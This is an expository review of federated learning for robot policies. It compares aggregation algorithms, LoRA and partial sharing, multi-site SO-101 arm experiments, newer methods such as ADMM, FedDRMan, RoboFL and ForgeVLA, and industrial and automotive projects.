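After 100 rounds each on π0.5, FedAvg succeeded in 97.5% of trials, FedAdam in 96.25% and FedProx in 94.25%. FedAdam succeeded in five fewer trials out of 400 than FedAvg, which could be chance. FedProx succeeded in 13 fewer, which is harder to attribute to chance.

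Duan and colleagues suggest that FedAdam added little because every client already used a version of Adam. They argue that FedProx's penalty slowed useful learning as well as drift.

This comparison is weak evidence about harder cases. FedAvg was close to the maximum score, so no alternative could have beaten it by much, and each alternative ran with only one setting of its main parameter. SmolVLA would have been a better test, because its federated version trailed the centralised one by almost 15 points. In FLAME, where there was plenty of room to improve, FedOpt did worse than FedAvg on the box task and slightly better on the block task. Papers on methods designed for robots report larger gains. For example, *FedDRMan* (2026), a method for robots with different tasks, reached up to 80.7% on LIBERO, 11.6 points above the best federated alternative in the paper.

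### Smaller updates and slower learning

What the clients trained and shared mattered more than how the server combined it. Duan and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA:

| Policy | Full update | Success | LoRA update | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 7.24 GB | 97.5% | 0.24 GB | 97.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.24 GB | 91.0% | 0.77 GB | 87.0% |
| SmolVLA | 0.81 GB | 75.25% | 0.08 GB | 55.25% |

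For π0.5, LoRA's smaller update did not reduce final success. LoRA reduced success more for policies with weaker pretraining, perhaps because a small adapter cannot express the large changes these policies need.

Part of the deficit comes from LoRA rather than federation. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, centralised SmolVLA averaged 74% with LoRA and 85% when trained from scratch. Under FedAvg, it averaged 65% with LoRA and 80% from scratch. LoRA therefore lowered the average by about 11 points even with pooled data, and by about 15 points with federated data.

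LoRA also needed more rounds than full fine-tuning. With LoRA, π0.5 lagged by about 20 rounds and caught up by round 100, while GR00T lagged by 40 to 60. SmolVLA needed 160 rounds to reach a level that full fine-tuning had passed by round 60.

Even so, the slower training used less bandwidth. For SmolVLA, 160 LoRA updates come to about 13 gigabytes per client, compared with 49 gigabytes for 60 full updates. But the client has to train for 40,000 steps instead of 15,000, so LoRA suits a site that is short of bandwidth better than one that is short of computing time.

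### Sharing only part of the policy

Clients can also share only part of the policy. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, the shared part was either the backbone, which processes images and instructions, or the action head, which turns the backbone's output into movements. Each client trained both parts but sent only the shared part to the server. After training, each client tested its policy, which combined the shared and local parts, on its own five tasks.

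The best part to share differed between policies. SmolVLA benefited most from sharing only part of the model: its clients averaged 85.75% with a shared backbone and personal action heads, compared with 75.25% for the fully shared policy. π0.5 hardly changed, at 97.25%. GR00T fell from 91% to 86.25% with a shared action head and to 71.25% with a shared backbone.

SmolVLA's gain is hard to interpret because each personal policy performs only five tasks, while the fully shared one performs 40. A client trained alone might have scored just as well on its own tasks, but Duan and colleagues don't report that comparison.

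Partial sharing also leaves the federation without a general policy. The server's model scored 0% in every configuration tested, because its shared part had only worked with the clients' private parts. A new site could not simply download the model and use it.

### When the objects move

Duan and colleagues then tested the finished policies on LIBERO-PRO, which alters the LIBERO tasks by rewording the instructions, changing the objects' appearance, swapping their positions, or setting a different goal.

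All the policies coped well with new wording and almost completely failed with new goals, where none exceeded 5%. Centralised training did better when objects looked different, for example by 87.5% to 83.5% with π0.5. When objects swapped positions, the federated policies did better:

| Objects in swapped positions | Federated | Centralised |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 43.25% | 22.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 8.75% | 2.0% |
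| SmolVLA | 0.5% | 0.0% |

A possible reason is that policies often memorise where the objects stood in training. A federated client can memorise only the layouts of its own five tasks, and averaging may cancel what only one client has memorised. A centralised policy sees all 40 layouts in one run and can memorise them all. Duan and colleagues propose this explanation but did not test it.

The large difference for π0.5 may have a simpler cause, since the centralised policy came from elsewhere and its training recipe may have differed. For example, Hugging Face, which maintains LeRobot, produced one public π0.5 policy for LIBERO by training the original developer's version for another 6,000 steps, with batches of 256 examples on eight H100 processors. A different recipe could affect how much a policy memorises, with or without averaging.

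GR00T is the fairer comparison, because Duan and colleagues trained both versions. The federated version succeeded in 35 of 400 trials and the centralised version in 8. This supports the idea that averaging helps, but the federated version still failed about nine times in ten when someone moved the objects, so it is not robust in practice. SmolVLA's two successes against none are no evidence either way.

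### Real arms

In LIBERO, all clients use the same simulated robot, so they differ only in their tasks. To test clients whose robots also differ, Duan and colleagues ran π0.5 on SO-101 arms, a low-cost open-source design, at two and then three sites. The six tasks were versions of "put the green cube on top of the blue cube" with different colours. Each task had 50 demonstrations, all from the site that owned it.

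In the two-site experiment, each site contributed data on three tasks. In the three-site experiment, each site contributed data on both stacking orders of one pair of colours, so it had no data on the third colour. The researchers tested the policies on all six tasks at every site, with ten trials per task, and an operator judged each attempt.

| | Trials | Federated | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
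| Two sites | 120 | 55.0% | 70.8% |
| Three sites | 180 | 43.3% | 67.8% |

Both differences are larger than chance would normally produce, but they do not show that the gap grows with the number of sites, because the two experiments trained separate policies and divided the tasks differently.

The federated policy usually reached for the correct cube but then failed to grip it firmly or place it accurately. It had apparently learned which cube to move but lost some precision in moving it.

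A follow-up in a simulated copy of one site gave the same ranking. Over 258 cube layouts taken from the demonstrations, the centralised three-site policy completed 13.6% of the stacks and the federated one 7.8%. The centralised policy also did better when the cubes were up to 5 centimetres from those positions. Both scores are far below those on the real arms, so the simulation is more useful for comparing the policies than for estimating how well either works.

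### Wrists 101.8 degrees apart

Duan and colleagues think the gap probably arose because the sites differed in more than their tasks. Cameras, lighting and backgrounds varied, but the most striking difference was in the recorded movements. At two of the sites, the angles for wrist roll, the joint that rotates the gripper, lay on opposite sides of zero. The angles from one site would have to move by 101.8 degrees on average to match the other site's distribution.

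Such offsets are easy to produce because people calibrate these arms by hand. Hugging Face's *SO-101* guide tells the user to move every joint to the middle of its range, confirm the position, and then move each joint through its full range. The guide stresses that careful calibration allows a network trained on one robot to work on another. NVIDIA's *Calibrating the SO-101* tells users to take particular care with the wrist, which can turn through almost a full rotation. NVIDIA added two black dots to the gripper to help users find its centre.

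Suppose the same physical wrist position reads +50 degrees at one site and −50 degrees at another. Each client learns the correct value for its own arm. If averaging produces a policy that outputs 0, the wrist will be 50 degrees off at both sites.

Centralised training uses the same contradictory numbers, but because they are in one dataset, the model can learn that one camera view goes with positive angles and another with negative ones. A federated client's data contains only one convention, so the model can't learn the difference from local training there. This would explain why pooling the data helped even though it didn't correct the calibration.

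However, the recorded angles cannot show how much of the offset comes from calibration rather than operators' habits, which Duan and colleagues also mention. A cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so two operators with identically calibrated arms could grip it by different faces and record wrist angles 90 degrees apart. Researchers could test the effect of calibration directly by recalibrating the arms, or subtracting a fixed offset from one site's recordings, and training again.

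DecentVLA, the account under which the researchers publish their trained models, notes in *GR00T N1.7 CubeStack* that one site's instructions were worded slightly differently. The average gripper command also varied, from 4.9 at one site to 19.8 at another.

Before training, the software rescales such numbers using their average and spread. For π0.5, the software calculated the average and spread from all the sites' data together. A real federation would have to share those statistics too, or let each site use its own scale, which could make the policies harder to average.

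### How much of the gap is due to the hardware?

Li and colleagues compared federated and centralised training on a single SO-101 arm, so calibration could not differ between clients. Four clients each trained SmolVLA on one task. The FedAvg policy succeeded in 88.8% of trials and the centrally trained policy in 96.9%, a smaller gap than Duan and colleagues found across sites.

Almost all of that gap came from one task, stacking, where FedAvg scored 62.5% and centralised training 92.5%. The two were nearly equal on picking and placing, sorting, and folding. Stacking is also the only kind of task in the multi-site experiments. A 30-point gap on a single arm suggests that averaging can impair precise movements even when the hardware is identical, although SmolVLA's weaker pretraining may have widened the gap.

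The multi-site experiments also used relatively little federated training. DecentVLA's *pi0.5 CubeStack* page lists 30 rounds of 250 steps for the three-site policy, compared with 100 rounds in the simulated comparison of algorithms. According to DecentVLA, the centralised policy trained for 22,500 steps, the same as the three clients combined. That is a fair match in total computation, but each client took only 7,500 steps in sequence, a third as many as the centralised policy. More rounds might have narrowed the gap.

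These experiments also used only one model of arm. In the closest test with different robots, Li and colleagues trained SmolVLA on recordings from four types of arm, with one type per client. FedAvg's errors in predicting the recorded actions were 4.3% larger than those of centralised training. That is encouraging, but they did not run these policies on the robots, and FLAME showed that prediction errors can be a poor guide to task success.

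DecentVLA reports that Duan and colleagues trained GR00T on the same cube tasks, but they published real-robot results only for π0.5. It is therefore unknown whether strong pretraining matters as much on real arms as it seemed to in simulation.

For a site deciding whether to join a federation, the more important comparison is with training alone. The researchers trained policies on individual sites' data, but DecentVLA gives no scores for them. It describes one that learned only its site's two tasks and was expected to fail the other four, which involved a colour it had never seen. A policy that performed its own two tasks perfectly and failed the other four would score 33%, compared with 43.3% for the federated policy. With two sites, the equivalent figures are 50% and 55%, but at least one of those sites had demonstrations with all three colours, so its policy might have managed some of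 the other site's tasks too.

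## What can be done when sites have different tasks, robots and habits?

Researchers have tried two kinds of remedies for clients whose updates push a shared policy in different directions. One keeps a single policy and corrects for how each client skews it. The other averages only compatible clients or compatible parts of their models. Both have outperformed FedAvg in their proposers' experiments, but most of those experiments vary only the tasks. None uses arms with different calibrations, and calibration differences may have been the main difficulty in Duan and colleagues' multi-site tests.

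### Correcting each client's pull

Li and colleagues train VLA models with an older optimisation technique, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). Each client *k* trains its own model *w*ₖ, and the aim is to minimise the clients' total loss under the condition that every *w*ₖ ends up equal to the shared model *w*. To enforce the condition, each client stores a correction *u*ₖ, which starts at zero and adds up its disagreements with the shared model over all rounds. A round has four steps:

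1. The client adds the latest disagreement to its correction: *u*ₖ ← *u*ₖ + (*ŵ*ₖ − *w*), where *ŵ*ₖ is its result from the previous round.
2. It trains *w*ₖ to lower *F*ₖ(*w*ₖ) + (ρ/2)‖*w*ₖ − *w* + *u*ₖ‖².
3. It exaggerates the change: *ŵ*ₖ = α*w*ₖ + (1 − α)*w*. With α = 1.8, the value in these experiments, *ŵ*ₖ is 1.8 times as far from the shared model as *w*ₖ is.
4. The server averages *ŵ*ₖ + *u*ₖ over all clients to get the next *w*.

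With *u*ₖ fixed at zero and α = 1, this is FedProx. The correction lets ADMM reach the pooled optimum, while FedProx stops short of it. The two gripper sites from before have best heights of 0 and 4, and their pooled optimum is 3. With ρ = 1, α = 1 and a start at 0, ADMM moves the shared height to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.63, halving the remaining gap each round. FedProx with the same penalty settles at 2.4. By the end, ADMM's corrections are −3 and +3, so the penalty pulls the first site towards 6 and the second towards 0. Each site's own data pulls the other way, and both finish at 3.

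The losses in that example are simple curves with one lowest point, and the sites minimise them exactly. A VLA model's loss is far more complicated, and Li and colleagues replace the exact minimisation with 100 training steps. The example therefore shows why the method might work but does not prove that it will. In their ten-client LIBERO experiment with SmolVLA, they also tested DiLoCo, which, like FedAvgM, carries part of each round's change into the next round.

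| Success rate, trained from scratch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-VLA (ADMM) | 80% | 91% | 92% | 71% | 83.5% |
| DiLoCo | 77% | 93% | 90% | 76% | 84.0% |
| FedAvg | 76% | 89% | 91% | 63% | 79.8% |
| Centralised | 81% | 95% | 94% | 70% | 85.0% |

Co-VLA and DiLoCo perform equally well here, and both recover most of what FedAvg loses. Co-VLA, which uses ADMM, has a stronger advantage with LoRA adapters. It averaged 73.5% with them, close to the 74.3% from centralised training, while FedAvg reached 64.8% and DiLoCo 59%. Li and colleagues think this is because ADMM pushes all clients towards the same two LoRA factors, so averaging the factors separately does less damage. FLoRA reached 73.3% but took three times as many rounds.

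Co-VLA's clearest gain came on the SO-101 arm, where it succeeded in 39 of 40 stacking trials, compared with 37 for centralised training, 27 for DiLoCo and 25 for FedAvg. The two-trial lead over centralised training means little because the four clients together processed four times as many training samples as the centralised run. The lead over FedAvg is more convincing because both methods had the same training budget.

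On recordings from four types of robot arm, Co-VLA's errors in predicting actions were 1.3% larger than those of centralised training, while FedAvg's were 4.3% larger. The client with the least data improved most.

A round of ADMM took only slightly longer than a round of FedAvg (81.7 seconds compared with 81.2), and the updates are the same size. But each client has to store its correction between rounds, and in these experiments every client took part in every round. That could be easier to arrange with a few companies than with thousands of vacuum cleaners.

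### Averaging only clients that fit together

If clients' tasks differ enough, a single shared model may not work well for any of them. In *FedDRMan*, the server can maintain several shared models and average only within groups of similar clients. It measures how far and in which direction each client's model has moved from the common starting point, then compares the directions pair by pair. It groups the clients so that similarity is high within groups and low between them. The researchers fix the number of groups in advance.

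During local training, each client also keeps a frozen copy of the server's model as a teacher and penalizes its own model when its internal features and predicted actions move far from the teacher's. The server then strengthens weak parts of the averaged update, because averaging shrinks any change that only one client needs. It splits the update to each weight matrix into independent directions, each with a strength. If the strengths are 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the threshold is 90% of their total, the first three reach it with 18 out of 20, so the server raises the last two to the level of the third, giving 10, 5, 3, 3 and 3. This step can amplify noise as well as one client's rare skill, since either can appear as a weak direction.

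*FedDRMan* averaged an 80.7% success rate across three LIBERO suites, 11.6 points above FedAvg. For each suite, five clients held uneven mixtures of its tasks. All five were in a single group, so the gain came from the teacher and the rebalancing, not from grouping. The gain was 20 points on the Spatial suite, about 13 on Object and 2 on Goal.

Centralised training averaged 54.1% in this experiment, 15 points below FedAvg, which makes it a poor upper limit. Its best result on two of the three suites came in the last of 50 rounds, so it may have needed more training.

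Grouping mattered when clients came from different suites. With two clients from Object and two from Goal:

| Success rate | Object | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 15% | 48% |
| FedAvg over all four | 18% | 0% |
| Averaging within groups only | 70% | 60% |
| Full method | 85% | 70% |
| Full method without grouping | 0% | 0% |
| Centralised | 78% | 78% |

Most of the improvement over FedAvg came from separating the two suites. The researchers set the number of groups to two, and in all 30 rounds they examined, the server put the two Object clients in one group and the two Goal clients in the other. In effect, it trained one policy per suite. Each client still gained a lot from its partner in the same suite but learned nothing from the other suite. In a federation of four companies with unrelated lines of work, the same procedure could leave every company training alone.

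### Sharing experts within one model

A model can also keep clients' skills in separate parts of its network. A mixture of experts contains several small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them process each piece of the input. Miao and colleagues' FedVLA system uses this design and adds a learned threshold for each expert, which stays inactive if the router's score for it is below that threshold. On average, only about 1.2 experts process each piece of input, which saves computation on the robot.

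The clients count how often they use each expert in each layer and send the counts with their updates. The server gives more weight to clients whose pattern of use resembles the others'. For example, if two clients use exactly the same experts and a third uses entirely different ones, the weights are 40%, 40% and 20%. This limits the damage an unusual client can do to the shared model, but it also gives the least influence to the site with the most unusual experience, which the other sites may lack.

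Miao and colleagues tested the system with four clients, each with one task. In simulation it succeeded in 63.3% of trials, compared with 51.7% for FedAvg and 65% for centralised training. On a real UR3 arm, with tasks such as opening a drawer and sorting pill bottles, it succeeded in 63.3% of trials, compared with 53.3% for FedAvg and 63.4% for centralised training. The clients shared only the middle part of the network and kept their own input and output layers, so these rates are for personalised policies.

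Experts seem to make a model harder to average. When Miao and colleagues kept the experts but replaced their weighting with plain FedAvg, success on the real arm fell to 26.7%, half of what the ordinary FedAvg baseline achieved. A likely reason is that expert 3 can learn different jobs at two clients, so averaging the two versions destroys both. Part of the special weighting's benefit therefore comes from fixing a problem that the experts introduced.

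Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in RoboFL by giving each client its own expert. Each client trains one ordinary LoRA adapter and uploads it to the server. The server keeps each adapter as a separate expert instead of averaging them, so eight clients produce a model with eight experts. The server then trains a router to choose among the experts while it continues to train the experts themselves.

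The clients never receive this large model. At the end of the round, the server multiplies out each pair of LoRA factors to avoid the averaging mismatch, then combines the experts into one global adapter. Each client gets back an equal blend of the global adapter and its own refined expert, compressed to the original size. Each client sends and receives a total of 312 mebibytes per round, the same as with FedAvg on a single adapter, compared with 2,363 mebibytes for an adapted version of FedVLA.

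| Success rate | RoboFL | FedAvg | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 (50 simulated tasks) | 83.12% | 78.92% | 81.60% |
| RLBench (8 simulated tasks) | 41.25% | 27.75% | 52.75% |
| Franka arm (6 real tasks) | 59.17% | not tested | 46.94% |

RoboFL's server also trains on its own robot data, so the method is not purely federated. The server holds the demonstrations for 7 of the 50 RoboTwin tasks, 2 of the 8 RLBench tasks and 2 of the 6 Franka tasks, and it takes as many training steps per round as a client. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because a server is usually the best-equipped machine and a router needs training data from several tasks. However, a neutral coordinator between competitors may not have the varied demonstrations this requires.

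RoboFL's lead over FedAvg probably comes partly from the server's data. On RLBench, FedAvg scored 0% on the two tasks that only the server held, while RoboFL scored 26% and 50%. RoboFL led by 13.5 points across all eight tasks, but by only about 5 on the other six (42.3% against 37%). The advantage from the server's data is less clear on RoboTwin, where FedAvg reached 98% on one of the server's tasks, placing a burger and fries. None of the published variants separates the effect of the server's data from that of the slots and the router.

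Extra data can't explain the lead over centralised training, because centralised training used all the demonstrations. On RoboTwin the lead is only 1.5 points, from one training run per method, and Zhang and colleagues caution against reading much into differences of a few points. The 12-point lead on the Franka arm, over 360 trials per method, is too large to be explained by chance variation between trials. It was largest on stacking cups (68% against 42%), a task for which only one client had data. In centralised training, a small adapter has to fit all six tasks at once, so keeping skills apart may help. The two methods may also have received different amounts of training, so the result doesn't show that federated training is better in general.

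### Recordings without instructions

Working robots record what they see and do, but usually nobody writes down the task, which a VLA model needs as an instruction during training. Sending the recordings to outside labellers would defeat the purpose of keeping them local, as the Roomba images showed. In *ForgeVLA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), each client labels its own recordings automatically.

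The server trains a classifier on a small public dataset of robot recordings with instructions, then sends it to the clients. Given images and actions, the classifier picks the most likely instruction from a fixed list. On LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks, it was right 98% of the time when trained on 90% of the labelled data, 92% with 20%, and 77% with a single example per task. A larger adapter raised the last figure to about 86%.

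These results are good for a list of ten instructions, but the classifier can only choose instructions already on the list, and it learned from examples of the same tasks in the same simulator. A factory whose procedure appears in no public dataset would get a wrong label, and its client would then train on that label.

ForgeVLA also adds a training loss that pushes the representations of different tasks apart. Zhou and colleagues added it because they found that FedAvg's policies represented different tasks in nearly the same way, which made "open the drawer" and "push the plate" hard to distinguish. The loss requires each client to upload its average representation of each of its tasks, which also reveals to the server which tasks the client performs.

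ForgeVLA also changes how the server combines updates. If one client's update is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which gives each client only half of its change. ForgeVLA instead looks for a combined update that gives every client close to its full change, here (1, 1). This could produce a very large update when two clients' updates point in nearly opposite directions, so a penalty keeps the result near the ordinary average. With the published settings, the example gives about (0.92, 0.92).

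In the main experiment, each of ten clients had three tasks:

| Success rate | ForgeVLA | FedAvg | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 55.2% | 28.8% | 75.8% |
| Object | 98.6% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| Spatial | 72.6% | 68.6% | 85.8% |
| Long | 63.6% | 52.8% | 79.0% |

On the Goal suite, FedAvg had a success rate of 28.8%. Adding only the averaging rule raised that to 49%, while adding only the extra loss raised it to 36.2%. ForgeVLA's policies also ran on a real SO-101 arm, but only as a demonstration, with no success rates reported.

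Zhou and colleagues argue that the blurring of tasks is separate from client drift, because it persists when clients take only one local step per round. That argument is doubtful, since their implementation counts a full pass over a client's data as one step, so clients can still drift substantially. FedProx, which should reduce drift, did lower success on Goal in their tests, from 28% to 11.2% with a weak penalty and to 4.2% with a strong one. But a penalty that holds clients near a poor shared model would also slow their learning, and training lasted only 20 rounds.

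### Grasps and joint forces

Some federations need a model for only one part of the robot's job, and these models are much smaller. In *MTF-Grasp*, Zaland, Elmroth and Bhuyan (2025) trained a network to find good places to grip an object from a colour and depth image. They focused on robots with very few examples, because models trained on so few tend to memorise them.

In one method, the server ranks the robots by how many examples they have and how evenly those cover the types of object. A robot with 52, 76 and 88 examples of three types ranks above one with 3, 100 and 2. In each round, the top robots train first and pass their models to the others, which therefore start from a better model than the server's latest average. The top robots then collect the trained models, average them and send the averages to the server. The total traffic is the same as with FedAvg, but a top robot receives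 its neighbours' individual models.

With seven simulated clients and the Cornell dataset of 885 images, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 85.7% when two clients held about half the data, and from 74.2% to 81.4% when they held about 80%. FedNova, a simpler method that adjusts for some clients taking more local steps than others, achieved much of this gain, reaching 82.9% and 80% respectively. Zaland and colleagues measured accuracy on images and did not run the grasps on a robot.

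An arm's inverse dynamics model calculates the forces its joints need to produce a desired movement. The recordings used to train such a model are often confidential because manufacturers treat them as intellectual property. In *Informed Federated Learning to Train a Robotic Arm Inverse Dynamic Model*, Jimenez-Perera, Valencia-Vidal and colleagues (2025) had robots learn from movements in different workspaces, the regions an arm moves through. A local model may therefore be reliable in one region and poor in another, which plain averaging doesn't account for. A custom method of combining the local models improved the federated model's accuracy by about 20%.

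### Why the scores cannot be ranked across papers

It would be tempting to put all these methods in one league table, since several papers use LIBERO. But plain FedAvg, which should be the common reference point, gets completely different scores on the same ten Goal tasks:

| | Policy | Clients | Rounds | FedAvg | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | SmolVLA, 0.45 billion parameters | 10, one task each | 1,500 | 91% | 94% |
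| *FedDRMan* | small network, 5.4 million | 5, uneven mixtures | 50 | 70% | 60.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | InternVLA-M1, 3.9 billion | 10, three tasks each | 20 | 28.8% | 75.8% |

The largest policy did worst. Zhou and colleagues also gave each client one task, as Li and colleagues had, and FedAvg's success rate fell to 0.8%. The training schedule most likely explains the difference between the two studies. Li and colleagues' clients exchanged updates every 100 steps, while clients in this test made ten full passes over their data between exchanges and had only ten rounds.

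How researchers divide the data among clients can matter more than which method they use. In the same series of tests, FedAvg reached 17.6% with three tasks per client, 75.6% with five and 93.2% when every client had all ten. ForgeVLA's lead shrank from 24 points with three tasks to 2 points with ten, so how useful a method looks can depend heavily on which split its developers test.

Rebuilt baselines are another problem. FedVLA's code is not public, so Zhou and colleagues used a community version, which scored 0.2% on Goal with a much smaller policy than their own. *FedDRMan* used its own version, which scored 65%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on RoboTwin, a third version scored 79.3%, slightly above FedAvg. A large win over "FedVLA" may therefore be due more to the rebuilt copy than to Miao and colleagues' method.

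Findings that recur across such different set-ups are more reliable than any single score. FedProx did worse than FedAvg on average in *FedDRMan*'s single-suite tests (64.9% against 69.1%), as it did for Zhou and colleagues and for Duan and colleagues. For a new federation, more frequent averaging is probably the first thing to try, since it needs no new method. ADMM is a low-overhead next step if every site can take part in every round.

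## Who has tried it with real machines, and across organisations?

Several groups have tried federated learning with real robots, but mostly inside one laboratory or between partners that do not compete. Duan and colleagues used cube-stacking arms at separate sites. Zhang and colleagues collected their real-robot data on one Franka arm with one gripper and two cameras, so their four clients did not differ in hardware.

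### FLAIROP

FLAIROP (Federated Learning for Robot Picking) was a German-Canadian project that ran from 2021 to 2023. Its partners were the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), the automation company Festo, the University of Waterloo and the start-up DarwinAI. According to KIT's *Machine Learning* (2023), they set up five stations, two at KIT and three at Festo, where robot arms pick items out of bins.

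At each station, neural networks recognised the items in a camera image and chose where to grip them. The stations trained on different items, and Festo said the aim was for each robot to grip items that only the other stations had seen. The stations exchanged only network weights, through a central server, and kept their images and grasping points local.

The partners said the approach worked but published few numbers. Maximilian Gilles of KIT said the robots learned to pick unfamiliar articles reliably, and Festo's *International research project FLAIROP successfully completed* reports that data from different organisations improved the detection of grasping points, but neither announcement includes a success rate. KIT's *FLAIROP* page gives the goal as better performance than training with a single robot. Without a published comparison between the two, the size of any benefit is unknown.

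The technical work documents the data better than the federated training. *MetaGraspNet* (Gilles, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents 217,000 simulated images of bins containing 82 types of item, and more than 2,300 real images. It also includes a model of how suction cups seal and baseline tests of object and grasp detection, but no federated training. This is probably the simulated dataset that Gilles credited with teaching FLAIROP's robots to grip unfamiliar items. If so, some of the improvement may have come from the simulator and not from the exchange between stations. Simulated images are also less confidential than recordings from a customer's warehouse, so there is less reason to keep them apart.

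*Communication-Efficient Module-Wise Federated Learning for Grasp Pose Detection in Cluttered Environments* (2025) describes federated grasping as still in its early stages and notes that an earlier system handled only two-dimensional grasps.

### Robots that learned to spot obstacles

In *Federated Learning for Vision-based Obstacle Avoidance in the Internet of Robotic Things*, Yu, Peña Queralta and Westerlund (2022) trained a network to tell from a camera image whether the way ahead was blocked. Three small wheeled robots collected images in three real rooms. Each robot's laser rangefinder labelled the images, so nobody had to look at them. The researchers generated more images in a simulated hospital, office and warehouse.

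Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random blocked image as more likely to be blocked than a random free one, so guessing would score 0.5. In the real rooms, federated models scored between 0.83 and 0.92, while a model trained on pooled data from all three rooms scored between 0.56 and 0.70.

Something probably went wrong with the pooled training or its scoring, which makes federated learning's large lead hard to trust. One pooled model scored 0.08, meaning it ranked almost every pair of images the wrong way round. A model that had learned nothing would score about 0.5. Yu and colleagues left the differences for future research.

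They also trained models only on simulated images and tested them on a separate set of real ones. Models trained on a single simulated environment did poorly. Federated models improved when they combined environments, and pooled training matched them only when it used all three. The experiments never put simulated and real robots in the same federation. All training ran on one local server, and the robots only collected data and tried out the finished models.

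### Road vehicles

Cars are a natural next step because manufacturers already have large fleets on the road. Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software, can make little use of data from cars that customers have bought. AI Sweden, the country's national centre for applied AI, attributes this to privacy rules, which protect pedestrians as well as drivers, and to the bandwidth needed to upload everything. Training in the car would help with both problems, but most of the images have no labels.

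Zenseact is working on this with RISE, Sweden's state research institute. In November 2026, RISE's *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards* introduced their paper on training detection models across cars without sending images to a data centre, and on transferring knowledge between generations of cars. A new generation may have different sensors and a different network, so a server cannot average the new model's parameters with the old model's. In *DREAM*, a two-year project with a budget of 15.8 million Swedish kronor, RISE is studying knowledge distillation for this transfer, in which a new model learns to reproduce an old model's outputs, much as in Liu and colleagues' robot systems of 2019. DREAM also uses self-supervised learning, which trains on mostly unlabelled data.

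Early results suggest that federated learning is no more accurate than conventional training. *Towards Federated Fleet Learning Leveraging Unannotated Data*, a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, found it on par or slightly worse.

Cherukuri, Sha and Huang (2025), in *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, report higher accuracy from federated than from centralised training. They simulated cars that train object detectors on public driving images, with four or eight clients holding very unequal amounts of data. Their measure, mean average precision, combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. For YOLOv8, the best of the three fast detectors they compared, the scores were:

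| Dataset | Centralised | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| BDD100K | 61.4% | 61.5% |
| nuScenes | 56.3% | 60.6% |

The comparison favours FedAvg because the centralised model made 10 passes over the data, while each federated client made 30, three in each of ten rounds. The results show that federated detectors can learn well from uneven data, but not that they beat centralised ones given the same training. FedProx scored up to half a point higher than FedAvg, but took 15–18% longer and ran only once per setting.

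*Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) reports an experiment with drone images divided among four nodes. Federated training came close to centralised training and consistently beat training on one drone's data, which is the comparison that matters more to a potential participant.

### What training in a car would cost

Cherukuri and colleagues also measured the computing resources that local training needs. For YOLOv8 with FedAvg, a client short of memory does much better to process fewer images at a time than to shrink them:

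| Image size and batch | Memory | KITTI | BDD100K | Time for ten rounds, largest client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960 pixels, 32 images | 49.7 GiB | 90.2% | 66.7% | 29 minutes |
| 960 pixels, 4 images | 8.1 GiB | 88.9% | 62.9% | 41 minutes |
| 640 pixels, 32 images | 23.0 GiB | 87.5% | 61.5% | 16 minutes |
| 320 pixels, 32 images | 7.5 GiB | 71.2% | 41.2% | 8 minutes |

These times come from an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor that drew about 350 watts during training. A car's computer would probably take much longer, and it also has to drive the car. Training while the car is parked would avoid that conflict.

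The simulation did not model communication, but the detector's size gives a rough estimate of upload time. YOLOv8 has 68 million parameters, so a full update is about 273 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Cherukuri and colleagues cite 4 megabits per second per vehicle for one type of 5G connection, and at that rate the upload would take about nine minutes. They also cite 20 to 40 terabytes of sensor data per vehicle per day. Uploading even 20 terabytes at the same rate would take more than a year.

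Saving bandwidth is a much stronger reason to use federated learning for car detectors than for large robot policies, whose updates can run to several gigabytes. But a manufacturer that didn't use federated learning would rarely upload all its sensor data. It could collect only short clips of unusual situations.

Splitting the same data among more cars made learning harder. With KITTI's images divided among 60 clients, accuracy was 69.7%. When each client received five times as many images, many duplicated at other clients, accuracy rose to 88.1%. The total amount of training also rose, so the improvement does not come only from larger local datasets.

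### Flower and NVIDIA FLARE

Flower, an open-source framework for running a federation, handles the exchange between the server and the clients. Cherukuri and colleagues used it for their simulated cars, but had to add their own monitoring of memory and power.

Flower also provides an introductory example for robots, built on Hugging Face's LeRobot. It trains a policy on PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. By default it runs for 50 rounds with four clients in each, which takes about an hour on two RTX 3090 graphics cards. The instructions recommend 500 rounds with 200 local epochs each for good results. The same code can then run on separate machines, and users can add encrypted connections and client authentication.

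The example shows that a federation needs little programming, but it avoids the harder practical problems. Flower downloads one public dataset and divides it among the clients, so all the recordings already have the same format. Real sites would first have to agree on a format.

NVIDIA FLARE is another open-source toolkit for federated learning. RISE and Zenseact are evaluating it in the *DART* project for training driving models across organisations. Vinnova, the Swedish government's innovation agency, is funding the current phase with just under one million kronor from June 2026 to June 2027, according to its project record, *DART2*.

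### Do competitors train together?

None of these projects is a commercial system shared by competing companies. FLAIROP brought together a university and an industrial partner, and both KIT and Festo described training between companies as a future development. Abuibaid, Hegiste and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Federated Residual Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative Robot Skill Learning in Industry* that industrial use of collaborative robot learning remained limited because of restrictions on data sharing and the need for controllers that behave stably.

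Competitors would also have to agree on who runs the server. The operator decides how much each update counts, can use every version of the model, and might learn the other companies' secrets from their updates. A research institute would be more neutral, but someone would have to pay it after the grant ends.

The robot's manufacturer may be the easiest choice to run the server. Jan Seyler of Festo said that federated learning protects "our customers' data", which suggests that the manufacturer would run the server and its customers would be the clients. The customers would not have to deal with each other directly, but the manufacturer could sell the improved model to a customer's competitors.

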